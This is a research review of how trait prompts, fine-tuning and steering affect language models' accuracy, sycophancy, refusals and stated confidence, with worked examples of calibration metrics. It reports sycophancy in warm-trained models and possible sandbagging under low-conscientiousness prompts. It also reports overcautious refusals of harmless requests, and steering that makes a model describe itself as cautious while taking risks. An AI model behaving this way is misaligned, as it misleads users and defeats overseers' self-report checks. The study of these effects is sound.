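Trait prompts can change behaviour a great deal when the trait is directly relevant to the task. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. They used the adjective prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues at the strongest level, "extremely", and checked with a questionnaire that the trait scores moved as intended. The models then took multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, hazardous knowledge (about weapons, for example) and ethics. In a test of sycophancy, a user rejected the model's answer to a factual question, and the researchers counted how often the model changed it.

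Low conscientiousness had by far the largest effect. In the three models that Fitz and colleagues discuss in detail (GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick), it lowered scores on the safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points and substantially reduced general knowledge. They also report that sycophancy got worse. GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive to the low-conscientiousness prompt, although it was relatively stable with the others.

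The prompt explains much of this. It describes the model as "extremely unsure", "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless", among other things. A model can follow such a description by picking wrong answers, as an actor playing a bad student would. Fitz and colleagues raise the similar possibility of sandbagging, in which the model performs below its ability because the prompt suppresses conscientiousness. The result shows that a trait prompt can change a model's choices as well as its self-descriptions, but this is little more than evidence that a model will do badly when told to. The word "unsure" also makes this prompt a poor choice for studying confidence.

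Some of the losses may also not have made the models less safe. A model that answers fewer questions about dangerous substances correctly is less useful to an attacker, yet Fitz and colleagues count a lower score on that test as a drop in safety. The ethics scores are easier to interpret. A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered scores on everyday morality by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. This is hard to reconcile with the result for low conscientiousness alone, which reduced general knowledge scores substantially. Perhaps the instruction to be careless has less effect among many other adjectives, but Fitz and colleagues don't test this.

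The effects of other traits were smaller and varied between models. High extraversion reduced accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3 70B's score on everyday morality by 10.5 points but affected GPT-4.1 much less. High conscientiousness raised scores on moral duties by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama 3 70B, but slightly lowered them in Llama 4.

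Differences of this size could partly reflect wording. A prompt for neither high nor low agreeableness raised Llama 4's accuracy on common misconceptions by 9.2 points, more than high extraversion lowered it. Fitz and colleagues point out that a middling level is a change for a model that is agreeable by default, so the gain may be a real effect of the trait. But they used only one prompt format, and they acknowledge that small changes in wording can change results a lot. Wording alone might explain an effect of 5 points but is unlikely to explain one of 20 to 40.

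### Training models to be warm

A study from the Oxford Internet Institute provides stronger evidence, because its training examples were supposed to change only the manner of the answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher define warmth as the degree to which a model's text signals friendliness, trustworthiness and good intentions. Warmth isn't one of the Big Five traits, but it overlaps with agreeableness.

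The researchers began with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, without changing the meaning or facts. They compared a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the warm replies: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They used LoRA adapters for the first four and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o.

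To check that the training worked, the team measured the warmth of replies by using GPT-2, a small language model, to calculate whether each reply was more likely after words such as "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the team used the models from that point. Human raters also found these models' replies warmer than those of the original models.

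The warm and original models then answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and conspiracy theories, as well as questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o scored their free-text answers, and the researchers checked its scoring against human judgments. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase, allowing for differences between tasks and models, was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably refers to particular combinations of model and condition.

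People rarely ask chatbots exam questions with nothing else in the message, so Ibrahim and colleagues asked each question again and added a personal remark, a wrong belief or both. For example, they might add "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
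| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. Sadness had the most notable effect, while the results for anger and happiness did not differ significantly from those with no remark. A warm chatbot would therefore be least reliable with a user who writes that they feel awful, have taken paracetamol and think it is fine to take a cold remedy as well.

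Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's wrong belief. Only part of this is sycophancy in the strict sense, because warm models' error rate was also about 7 percentage points higher when the user expressed no belief. The gap grew to 11 points when the user expressed a wrong belief, so the belief accounts for roughly 4 of those points.

### Ruling out other causes of the errors

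Baines and colleagues showed with a neutral adapter that fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the trait. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further analyses to see whether something other than warmth could explain the errors.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that they had not lost ability in general. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

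Length, another possible cause, explains very little of the increase in errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the original ones, and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors. But the increase was still 6.99 points after allowing for length.

For the most informative comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these "cold" models ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. Something in the warm style of writing caused the errors,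 although Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

Finally, they put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training on the rewritten replies. Errors still increased, but less than with training, and not in every model or task. Accuracy fell most when users stated a wrong belief, by up to 14 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 12 for Llama 3.1 70B. This is a counterexample to the results on agreeable prompts and moral dilemmas, because here a prompt about manner affected whether the models got facts right.

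It is still unclear why warmth has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or withhold unwelcome truths to be kind, so a model that has learned from human conversation may link warmth with doing the same. They also mention that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during post-training. A simpler possible factor is that the rewriting instructions asked for validating language, and a model that has learned to validate feelings could easily go on to validate claims.

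The study measured models' errors but not how much doubt they expressed. It left out most answers in which a model said it could not answer, whether for safety reasons or for lack of knowledge. It therefore doesn't show whether warm models hedged less or gave wrong answers in the same tone as right ones. It also used models from 2024 and trained them with a short course of supervised fine-tuning, while real chatbots may be trained more carefully.

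### Trained traits against opposing prompts

If training changes a model's choices, a later prompt might undo the change. *More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two opposite preferences from the Myers-Briggs scheme. "Thinking" stresses logic and consistency in decisions, and "feeling" stresses empathy and personal values. The researchers used DPO to train a thinking version and a feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both versions learned from the same 12,159 pairs of answers, but the answer chosen for one version was rejected for the other.

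Prompts moved questionnaire answers much further than training did. One model chose the "feeling" answer 63.0% of the time by default, 39.1% after training for "thinking", and 8.7% with a "thinking" prompt. Yet the trained versions behaved very differently from each other in tasks. Their scores on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics stayed close to the original model's, with accuracy changing by less than 1.2 points in 22 of 24 comparisons.

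Several of the tasks relate to doubt and caution. In one, the model reads an indirect reply, such as "I'd rather just go to bed" in answer to an invitation, and decides whether it means yes, no, a conditional yes or something unclear. Llama 3.2 3B called 23.9% of the replies unclear by default, 72.4% after training for feeling and 2.7% after training for thinking. All four models shifted in the same directions, and all four interpreted the replies more accurately after training for thinking, so the feeling versions' extra uncertainty was not a sign of better judgment. In a film recommendation task, the feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B asked for more information in 74.8% of its responses, compared with 5.9% for the thinking version.

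To study the conflict between training and prompt, Liu, Wang and colleagues had a model choose between two machines that pay out rewards. They showed the model one past payout from one machine and three from the other, so it had less information about the first.

| Version of Llama 3.2 3B | Chose the less familiar machine | Same version with a thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
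| Trained for feeling | 31.3% | 66.3% |

The prompt reversed most of the trained change, but the two versions still differed by 12.3 points when given the same prompt. In a set of lottery choices, the prompt more than reversed the trained change. Training for feeling had raised the share of riskier choices from 54.5% to 69.7%, and adding the thinking prompt lowered it to 24.4%.

Across 138 comparisons of this kind, 73.9% of the trained changes kept their direction and 26.1% reversed. The first figure may overstate how durable training is, because a change counts as retained even if the opposing prompt removes nearly all of it, or if that prompt pushes the original model the same way. Comparing the trained and original models under the same prompt, as in the table, is a better test. Still, the results show that preferences learned from example answers can affect decisions the examples didn't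 cover, at least in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A cautious model might also refuse more often, which helps only when the request is harmful. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues used their trait adapters on Llama 3.1 8B to test refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. Agreeable people tend to do what others ask, but the definition used in training included not only trust and compliance but also concern for others, which is a reason to refuse.

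The researchers also measured how often the model complied with harmful requests written to get around its safeguards, and how often it refused harmless requests. Raising agreeableness reduced harmful compliance but increased refusals of harmless requests. Raising conscientiousness alone had little effect on either rate. With both adapters at suitable strengths, the model complied with fewer harmful requests and refused only slightly more harmless ones.

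The harmless requests showed that some of the agreeable model's apparent caution was indiscriminate, and that adding a second trait could reduce this side effect. The finding comes from one small model, and Baines and colleagues apparently chose the combination after seeing how each adapter worked alone, so the result needs repeating on other models and sets of requests.

### Steering self-description and behaviour separately

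The gap between self-description and behaviour could be a product of the tests, because a questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts and may put the model in different internal states. To reduce this problem, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used activation steering in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added the same direction at the same strength while the model answered questionnaires and while it did tasks.

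The models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B) played the card game and a similar game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but risks bursting it. They also answered the Big Five Inventory, which the researchers scored for a personality profile associated with risk-taking, and a questionnaire with direct questions about risky activities.

The researchers made steering directions from four kinds of material:

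- Instructions for the particular game, such as to flip as many cards as possible.
- The model's own decisions in the game, split into riskier and more cautious ones.
- Descriptions of a person who takes risks, without any mention of the games.
- Big Five profiles of such a person, without any mention of risk.

They steered each model toward and away from risk and measured the difference. They did the same with random directions for comparison, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random directions' average effect.

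| Source of the direction | Tests in which behaviour changed | Tests in which self-description changed |
|---|---|---|
| Game instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions and Big Five profiles combined | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Steering the models with directions made from trait descriptions changed how they described themselves but not how they played, even when the steering was stronger. Directions made from the models' own choices had a very large effect on how they played but little effect on how they described themselves.

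The game instructions seem to affect both, but much of their effect on play came from cues other than risk. "Flip as many cards as possible" suggests a large number as well as risk, so a direction made from it may just favour larger numbers. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve such cues from the direction, such as quantities and the wording of the task, only 32% of its effect on behaviour remained, compared with 74% for the directions made from the models' own choices.

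In another experiment, they combined a direction that changes behaviour (B) with one that changes self-description (S):

> v = (1 − β) × B + s × β × S

They then rescaled v to the usual steering strength. β, between 0.3 and 0.7, sets the share of S in the mixture, and s is either 1 or −1. When s was 1, self-description and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When s was −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, which would defeat a safety check that relied on asking the model about itself.

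However, the directions that changed play kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers used them in the other game, so they were not general risk-taking traits. They may control the number of cards or pumps rather than a disposition toward risk. That would also explain why *Your LLM, Your Style* obtained broader effects on choices. Its axes came from written contrasts between two courses of action in many everyday scenarios, so they depended less on the mechanics of any one game.

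### Why a score can fail where a prompt works

A trait prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour even if its trait score doesn't predict that behaviour. In the earlier example, the chatbot's neuroticism score varies by chance between 2.0 and 2.2 over ten runs. It recommends asking a pharmacist in three of ten separate conversations about paracetamol, also by chance, so the higher scores have no reason to go with the recommendations. If a trait prompt then raises the score to about 4.5 and the recommendations to nine out of ten, it has clearly changed both, but score differences among the ten new runs would still not predict which conversations include the recommendation.

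In much of their analysis, Han and colleagues tested each model in 27 runs, combining three ordinary system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, and looked for links between its questionnaire scores and its behaviour. Pooling the models adds real differences between them, but twelve models are few for finding such links. Their finding is good evidence against using a questionnaire in place of a test of behaviour, but weaker evidence on whether setting a trait can change behaviour.

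Their trait prompts did change self-descriptions greatly, but they changed choices very little. The difference from other studies seems to depend on how closely the intervention matches the task. "Extremely careless" strongly implies a way to take an exam, and a request for validating language implies something about how to treat a user's mistaken claim. "Agreeable" is a much weaker guide to whether to abandon a view on a moral dilemma. When a model has no obvious way to apply a trait word, the word is least likely to affect its choice.

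Training a model on examples of behaviour seems to change its behaviour more dependably than describing a character to it. The warm models and the feeling models both learned from complete replies, and both changed in tasks unlike their training examples. Kocielnik and colleagues found the same contrast in directions inside the models, each of which changed the kind of output it was made from, either choices or descriptions. They also cite a study in which models fine-tuned on risky choices came to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Training on behaviour may therefore link behaviour and self-description more strongly than a prompt does.

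None of these experiments shows clearly how neuroticism affects caution. In the study by Fitz and colleagues, the neurotic prompt made some models' moral answers worse, which suggests that sounding anxious does not necessarily improve a model's judgment. A useful test of a chatbot that gives medical advice would compare its answers with and without the trait, on questions where the right amount of caution is known. Giving a questionnaire in the same conversation could distort the result, because a model that has just described itself as worried may then act worried.

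## How to measure whether extra hedging is informative

Prompting a chatbot to be highly neurotic might lower its stated confidence equally on every answer, mostly on wrong answers, or at random. Some common measures of confidence improve even when the added doubt is unrelated to which answers are wrong, so researchers need more than one measure.

### Four chatbots with the same answers

Suppose four versions of a chatbot give identical answers to 100 questions about medicines, and 70 of the answers are correct. The versions differ only in the confidence they state:

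- The overconfident version states 90% on every answer.
- The uniform version states 70% on every answer.
- The informative version states 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are correct, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are correct.
- The random version also states 90% on 60 answers and 40% on 40, but picks them by chance, so 70% of each group is correct (42 and 28 answers).

The uniform, informative and random versions all have an average confidence of 70%, 20 points below the overconfident version's. A researcher who looked only at the average would think them equally cautious.

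### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure of calibration is probably expected calibration error (ECE), according to Sakai (2024), in *Evaluating System Responses Based On Overconfidence and Underconfidence*. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers by stated confidence, divides them into groups called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

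> ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |c − a|

N is the total number of answers, n is the number in the bin, c is the average confidence of those in the bin, and a is the share of those that are correct. Perfect calibration gives 0.

The overconfident version has only one bin, so its ECE is |0.90 − 0.70| = 0.20. The uniform version's ECE is |0.70 − 0.70| = 0. The informative version's ECE is also 0, because 54 of the 60 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, as are 16 of the 40 given with 40% confidence. The random version's ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.70| = 0.24.

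The choice of bins can change the ECE. If all 100 of the random version's answers were in one bin, the average confidence and the share correct would both be 0.70, so the ECE would be 0. Very small bins inflate the ECE through chance alone. If a perfectly calibrated chatbot states 70% confidence on ten answers, the share correct will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average.

ECE can also improve when a system becomes more confident in a wrong answer. In one of Sakai's examples, a system gives nine answers, and the three in its lowest bin each have 40% confidence. Two of the three are correct, so the system is underconfident in that bin. Raising its confidence in the wrong answer to 60% brings the bin's average confidence closer to the share correct, and the overall ECE falls from 0.178 to 0.156.

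### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by comparing each confidence rating p with the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

> Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better. With 90% confidence, a correct answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. The four scores are:

- Overconfident: (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25
- Uniform: (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21
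- Informative: (54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.15
- Random: (42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 28 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.27

If every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

> Brier score = A × (1 − A) + average of (c − a)² − average of (a − A)²

A is the share of all answers that are correct, and both averages weight the bins by size. The first term is 0.21 for all four versions because they give the same answers. The second is a penalty for poor calibration, and the third is a credit for sorting answers into more and less reliable groups. The informative version has no penalty and a credit of 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The random version has no credit and a penalty of 0.06. The same mix of ratings therefore lowers the score by 0.06 when the ratings track errors and raises it by 0.06 when they don't.

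The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) defines this as a rule under which a forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating the true probability. If an answer has a chance q of being correct and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

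Many calibration measures lack this property. Qiao and Zhao show that one of them, U-Calibration, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Their proofs concern idealised forecasters who know the true probability of each event, not language models. Still, training a chatbot to do well on such a measure might make it hedge too much.

### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 0.5, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly.

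With 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. AUROC counts each tie as half. In the overconfident and uniform versions, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50. In the informative version, the correct answer has the higher rating in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the ratings are equal in 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 pairs, so AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100 = 0.79. In the random version, the correct answer has the higher rating in 504 pairs and the ratings are equal in 1,092, so AUROC is (504 + 546) / 2,100 = 0.50.

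AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If the informative version lowered every rating by 30 points, its AUROC would still be 0.79, although it would be badly underconfident.

If a neurotic chatbot gets more easy questions wrong, its mistakes may be easier to recognise, and its AUROC could rise for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by having the default and neurotic versions rate the same set of answers.

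### Sakai's three measures

Sakai wanted to measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately, because they may need different remedies. He defines one reward for having low confidence when wrong (RO) and another for having high confidence when right (RU), and combines them in their harmonic mean (HMR):

> RO = 1 − average confidence on wrong answers
>
> RU = average confidence on right answers
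>
> HMR = 2 × RO × RU / (RO + RU)

RO is 1 if there are no wrong answers, and RU is 1 if there are no right answers. The harmonic mean of the two stays close to the smaller one, so an excellent RU can't make up for a very poor RO.

The overconfident version has an RO of 0.10 and an RU of 0.90, so its HMR is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 + 0.90) = 0.18. The uniform version has an RO of 0.30 and an RU of 0.70, so its HMR is 0.42. In the informative version, average confidence is (6 × 0.9 + 24 × 0.4) / 30 = 0.50 on wrong answers and (54 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.4) / 70 = 0.79 on right ones, so RO is 0.50, RU is 0.79 and HMR is 0.61. The random version averages 0.70 on both right and wrong answers, so its three values match the uniform version's.

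| Version | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | RO | RU | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Informative | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Random | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Sakai proves that HMR never improves when confidence falls on a right answer or rises on a wrong one, and shows that ECE and three other measures can improve then. One of the three is a version of the Brier score that uses the probability of every possible answer. The simpler version, with one rating per answer, doesn't have this fault, because its penalty is (p − 1)² for a right answer, which grows as p falls, and p² for a wrong one, which grows as p rises. The main advantage of Sakai's measures over the simpler Brier score is that RO and RU show which kind of error a system makes.

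### Why HMR can rise when confidence merely falls

Suppose a chatbot states the same confidence p on every answer and gets at least one answer right and one wrong. Its average confidence is then p on the wrong answers and p on the right ones, so RO = 1 − p and RU = p. They add up to 1, and therefore:

> HMR = 2 × (1 − p) × p / 1 = 2p(1 − p)

The result doesn't depend on accuracy, and it reaches its maximum of 0.50 when p is 50%. A chatbot that lowers its confidence from 95% to 50% on everything raises its HMR from about 0.10 to 0.50, whether it is right 10% or 90% of the time. In the example, a version that stated 50% on every answer would score better than the perfectly calibrated uniform version, even though 70% of its answers were correct. HMR is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

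This matters for Chen and colleagues' study of search judgments, which used Sakai's measures to compare traits. If a model starts out very confident, any trait that lowers its confidence on all judgments will raise its HMR.

A simple check is to compare HMR with 2m(1 − m), where m is the average confidence over all answers. If a chatbot is more confident on right answers than on wrong ones, its average confidence is above m on right answers and below m on wrong ones. RU is then greater than m and RO is greater than 1 − m, so HMR exceeds 2m(1 − m). The informative, uniform and random versions all have an m of 0.70, so the baseline is 0.42, and only the informative version exceeds it.

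### The value of doubt to a user

The uniform version has no calibration error and more than twice the HMR of the overconfident version, but its AUROC is still 0.50, so users still can't tell which answers to check. Random hedging is worse than none, since its ECE and Brier score are both higher than the overconfident version's.

Whether extra hedging improves calibration depends on how difficult the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, most of all on difficult tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. If a chatbot states 90% confidence in each answer on a test where it gets 95% right, lowering its stated confidence to 70% raises its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.25. Researchers who test an anxious chatbot only on hard questions may therefore mistake frequent hedging for well-judged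 hedging.

A scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) helps to show whether a model's doubt is informative. The paper proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

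The same rule can score a user who acts only on answers with a stated confidence above 75%:

- With the overconfident version, the user acts on everything and scores 70 − 3 × 30 = −20.
- With the uniform version, the user acts on nothing and scores 0.
- With the informative version, the user acts on 60 answers and scores 54 − 3 × 6 = 36.
- With the random version, the user also acts on 60 answers but scores 42 − 3 × 18 = −12.

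Blanket hedging prevents the loss here only by stopping the user from relying on the chatbot at all. It makes no difference for a user with a threshold of 50%, because the overconfident and uniform versions both score 40.

### Turning hedges into numbers

All these measures need numbers, but chatbots usually write "probably" rather than "70%". Researchers can convert hedges with a lexicon, a list that assigns a probability to each phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* for 115 phrases from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. It puts "impossible" at 0, "tossup" at 0.50 and "very likely" at about 0.85. When an answer contains several phrases, the researchers average the values, because listeners tend to do the same. "I think it is very likely safe" would score about 0.74, halfway between 0.63 for "I think"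 and 0.85 for "very likely".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how sure a statement sounds with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, which captures disagreement between readers that a single value would hide. Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. The average is α / (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means that readers agree more closely. For example, α = 8 and β = 2 give an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12, while α = 80 and β = 20 give the same average with a standard deviation of 0.04.

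To build their lexicon, Yeh and colleagues collected hedges from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model put each hedge into statements that nobody could check, so that knowledge of the facts would not affect the ratings. Several models then rated how confident each statement sounded. This approach accounts for context, but the spread of the ratings measures disagreement among models, which may differ from disagreement among people.

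Duan and colleagues tested whether the values people assign to hedging phrases also fit what models write. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of phrases to use, then used the human lexicon to convert the hedges in the models' answers to confidence scores. The scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning its wrong answers tended to sound surer than its right ones.

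They then fitted a new lexicon to each model's own answers, choosing the values that best predicted which answers were correct. A selection of the values for GPT-4o on science questions shows large differences:

| Phrase | Value from human ratings | Value fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

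Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that models and people understand the phrases differently, but the fitted values reflect how accurate GPT-4o was when it used a phrase, not how it would interpret the phrase in someone else's writing. On interpretation, they cite Belem and colleagues, who found that models' prior beliefs bias the numbers they assign to such expressions. Individual fitted values also look unreliable. A value of 0 for "likely" is implausible, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have the same value, which suggests that some of these values rest on few examples.

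The fitted lexicon raised GPT-4o's AUROC on school mathematics from 0.41 to around 0.6. A further correction reduced its average ECE on three tests from 0.131 to 0.028. Because this correction adjusts the scores without reversing their order, it can improve calibration but adds almost no information about which answers are doubtful.

In a study of traits, a lexicon based on human ratings estimates how much doubt a reader would perceive, but not whether the reader would act on it. A lexicon fitted separately to the default and neurotic versions, then tested on new questions, shows whether each version's wording carries information about its errors. If the neurotic version writes "I'm afraid it might" in every answer, that phrase can't help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, whatever value the lexicon assigns it.

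### A separate test for warnings

Measures of confidence don't cover warnings, because a correct answer can still need a warning. A chatbot may say with high confidence, and correctly, that the normal dose of paracetamol is safe for most adults, but it should still warn that exceeding that dose can damage the liver. Warnings can be measured by counting how often the model leaves them out when experts agree the request is risky enough to need one (misses) and how often it adds them to harmless requests (false alarms).

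Suppose a test contains 20 risky and 80 harmless requests, and two different neuroticism prompts produce these invented results:

| Version | Risky requests with a warning | Harmless requests with a warning | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Neurotic, indiscriminate | 18 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 2 | 56 |
| Neurotic, selective | 18 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 2 | 10 |

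Both neurotic versions warn about 90% of the risky requests. But the indiscriminate version also warns about 70% of the harmless ones, so only 18 of its 74 warnings are justified.

The indiscriminate version has 6 fewer misses than the default and 48 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than eight times as bad as a false alarm. Setting the penalty t / (1 − t) to eight gives t ≈ 0.89, which means that the chatbot should leave out a warning only when it is at least 89% sure that the request is harmless. Researchers should choose the weight given to misses before they see the results, since a high enough weight can justify almost any number of warnings.

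The requests should also come in closely matched pairs. One might ask about taking paracetamol with a cold remedy that already contains it, and the other about taking it with a plain honey lozenge. If a chatbot gives the same warning both times, it is probably reacting to the word "paracetamol" rather than to the risk. For the same reason, a warning should count as a success only if it names the actual danger. Researchers should count "consult a professional" separately because it fits almost any medical question.

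Test sets usually contain a much larger share of risky requests than a chatbot receives in ordinary use. If only 10 in 1,000 real requests were risky, the indiscriminate version would give 9 useful warnings and 693 false alarms. The selective version would still give about 124 false alarms.

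## Controlled experiments on traits and stated confidence

Few studies have set a trait and then asked the model how sure it is. The most thorough, by Chen and colleagues (January 2026), found that prompts for low conscientiousness and high neuroticism usually made models less confident, especially in their wrong answers. The study's measures can't show whether the added doubt was informative, but the averages behind them provide some evidence.

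### Ten trait prompts and 15,523 passages

Chen and colleagues adapted Jiang and colleagues' Personality Prompting method to have a language model write an instruction for each end of each Big Five trait. They compared the ten resulting prompts with a default that had no trait instruction.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 judged search results by reading a query and a passage and grading the passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each model then rated its confidence with the same trait prompt still in place. The passages came from LLMJudge and the 2019 and 2020 editions of a test from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. People had already graded all 15,523 passages, and a model's grade counted as correct only if it matched theirs exactly.

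Three of the models graded with two prompts. The short one only defined the grades, while the longer one also listed steps to consider, such as the likely intent of the search. Chen and colleagues call the longer one "chain of thought", but it includes an instruction to give the final score without any reasoning, so the models apparently wrote none. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B used only the short prompt. Each trait therefore has 24 comparisons with the default, one for each of the eight combinations of model and prompt on each of three collections.

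### How confidence changed

The paper reports Sakai's three measures (RO, RU and HMR) but not ECE or AUROC. It also omits the share of grades that were correct, so a reader can't work out how well calibrated the models were. However, RU is simply the average confidence on right answers, and 1 − RO is the average on wrong ones. Converted this way, the results for TREC 2020 are:

| Model and prompt | Default: right / wrong | High neuroticism: right / wrong | Low conscientiousness: right / wrong |
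|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short | 97.4 / 88.5 | 94.5 / 77.8 | 95.3 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, longer | 95.4 / 77.7 | 89.6 / 63.4 | 92.1 / 69.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, short | 94.6 / 73.4 | 87.3 / 64.3 | 92.5 / 68.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, longer | 28.2 / 64.5 | 23.7 / 28.9 | 32.0 / 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, longer | 97.8 / 88.8 | 96.4 / 88.0 | 95.6 / 87.2 |

Low conscientiousness had the most consistent effect. It lowered confidence in wrong answers and raised HMR in all 24 comparisons. It also lowered confidence in right answers in 18 of them, and five of the six exceptions were in Llama 3 8B.

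High neuroticism often had a larger effect, but it hardly changed DeepSeek-V3. Chen and colleagues write that it improved the overall balance, measured by HMR, in every other model. But in their table, HMR fell on all three collections for Llama 3 8B with the short prompt. On TREC 2019, for example, the model's confidence in its right answers dropped from 51.5% to 29.1%, and HMR fell from 0.461 to 0.411.

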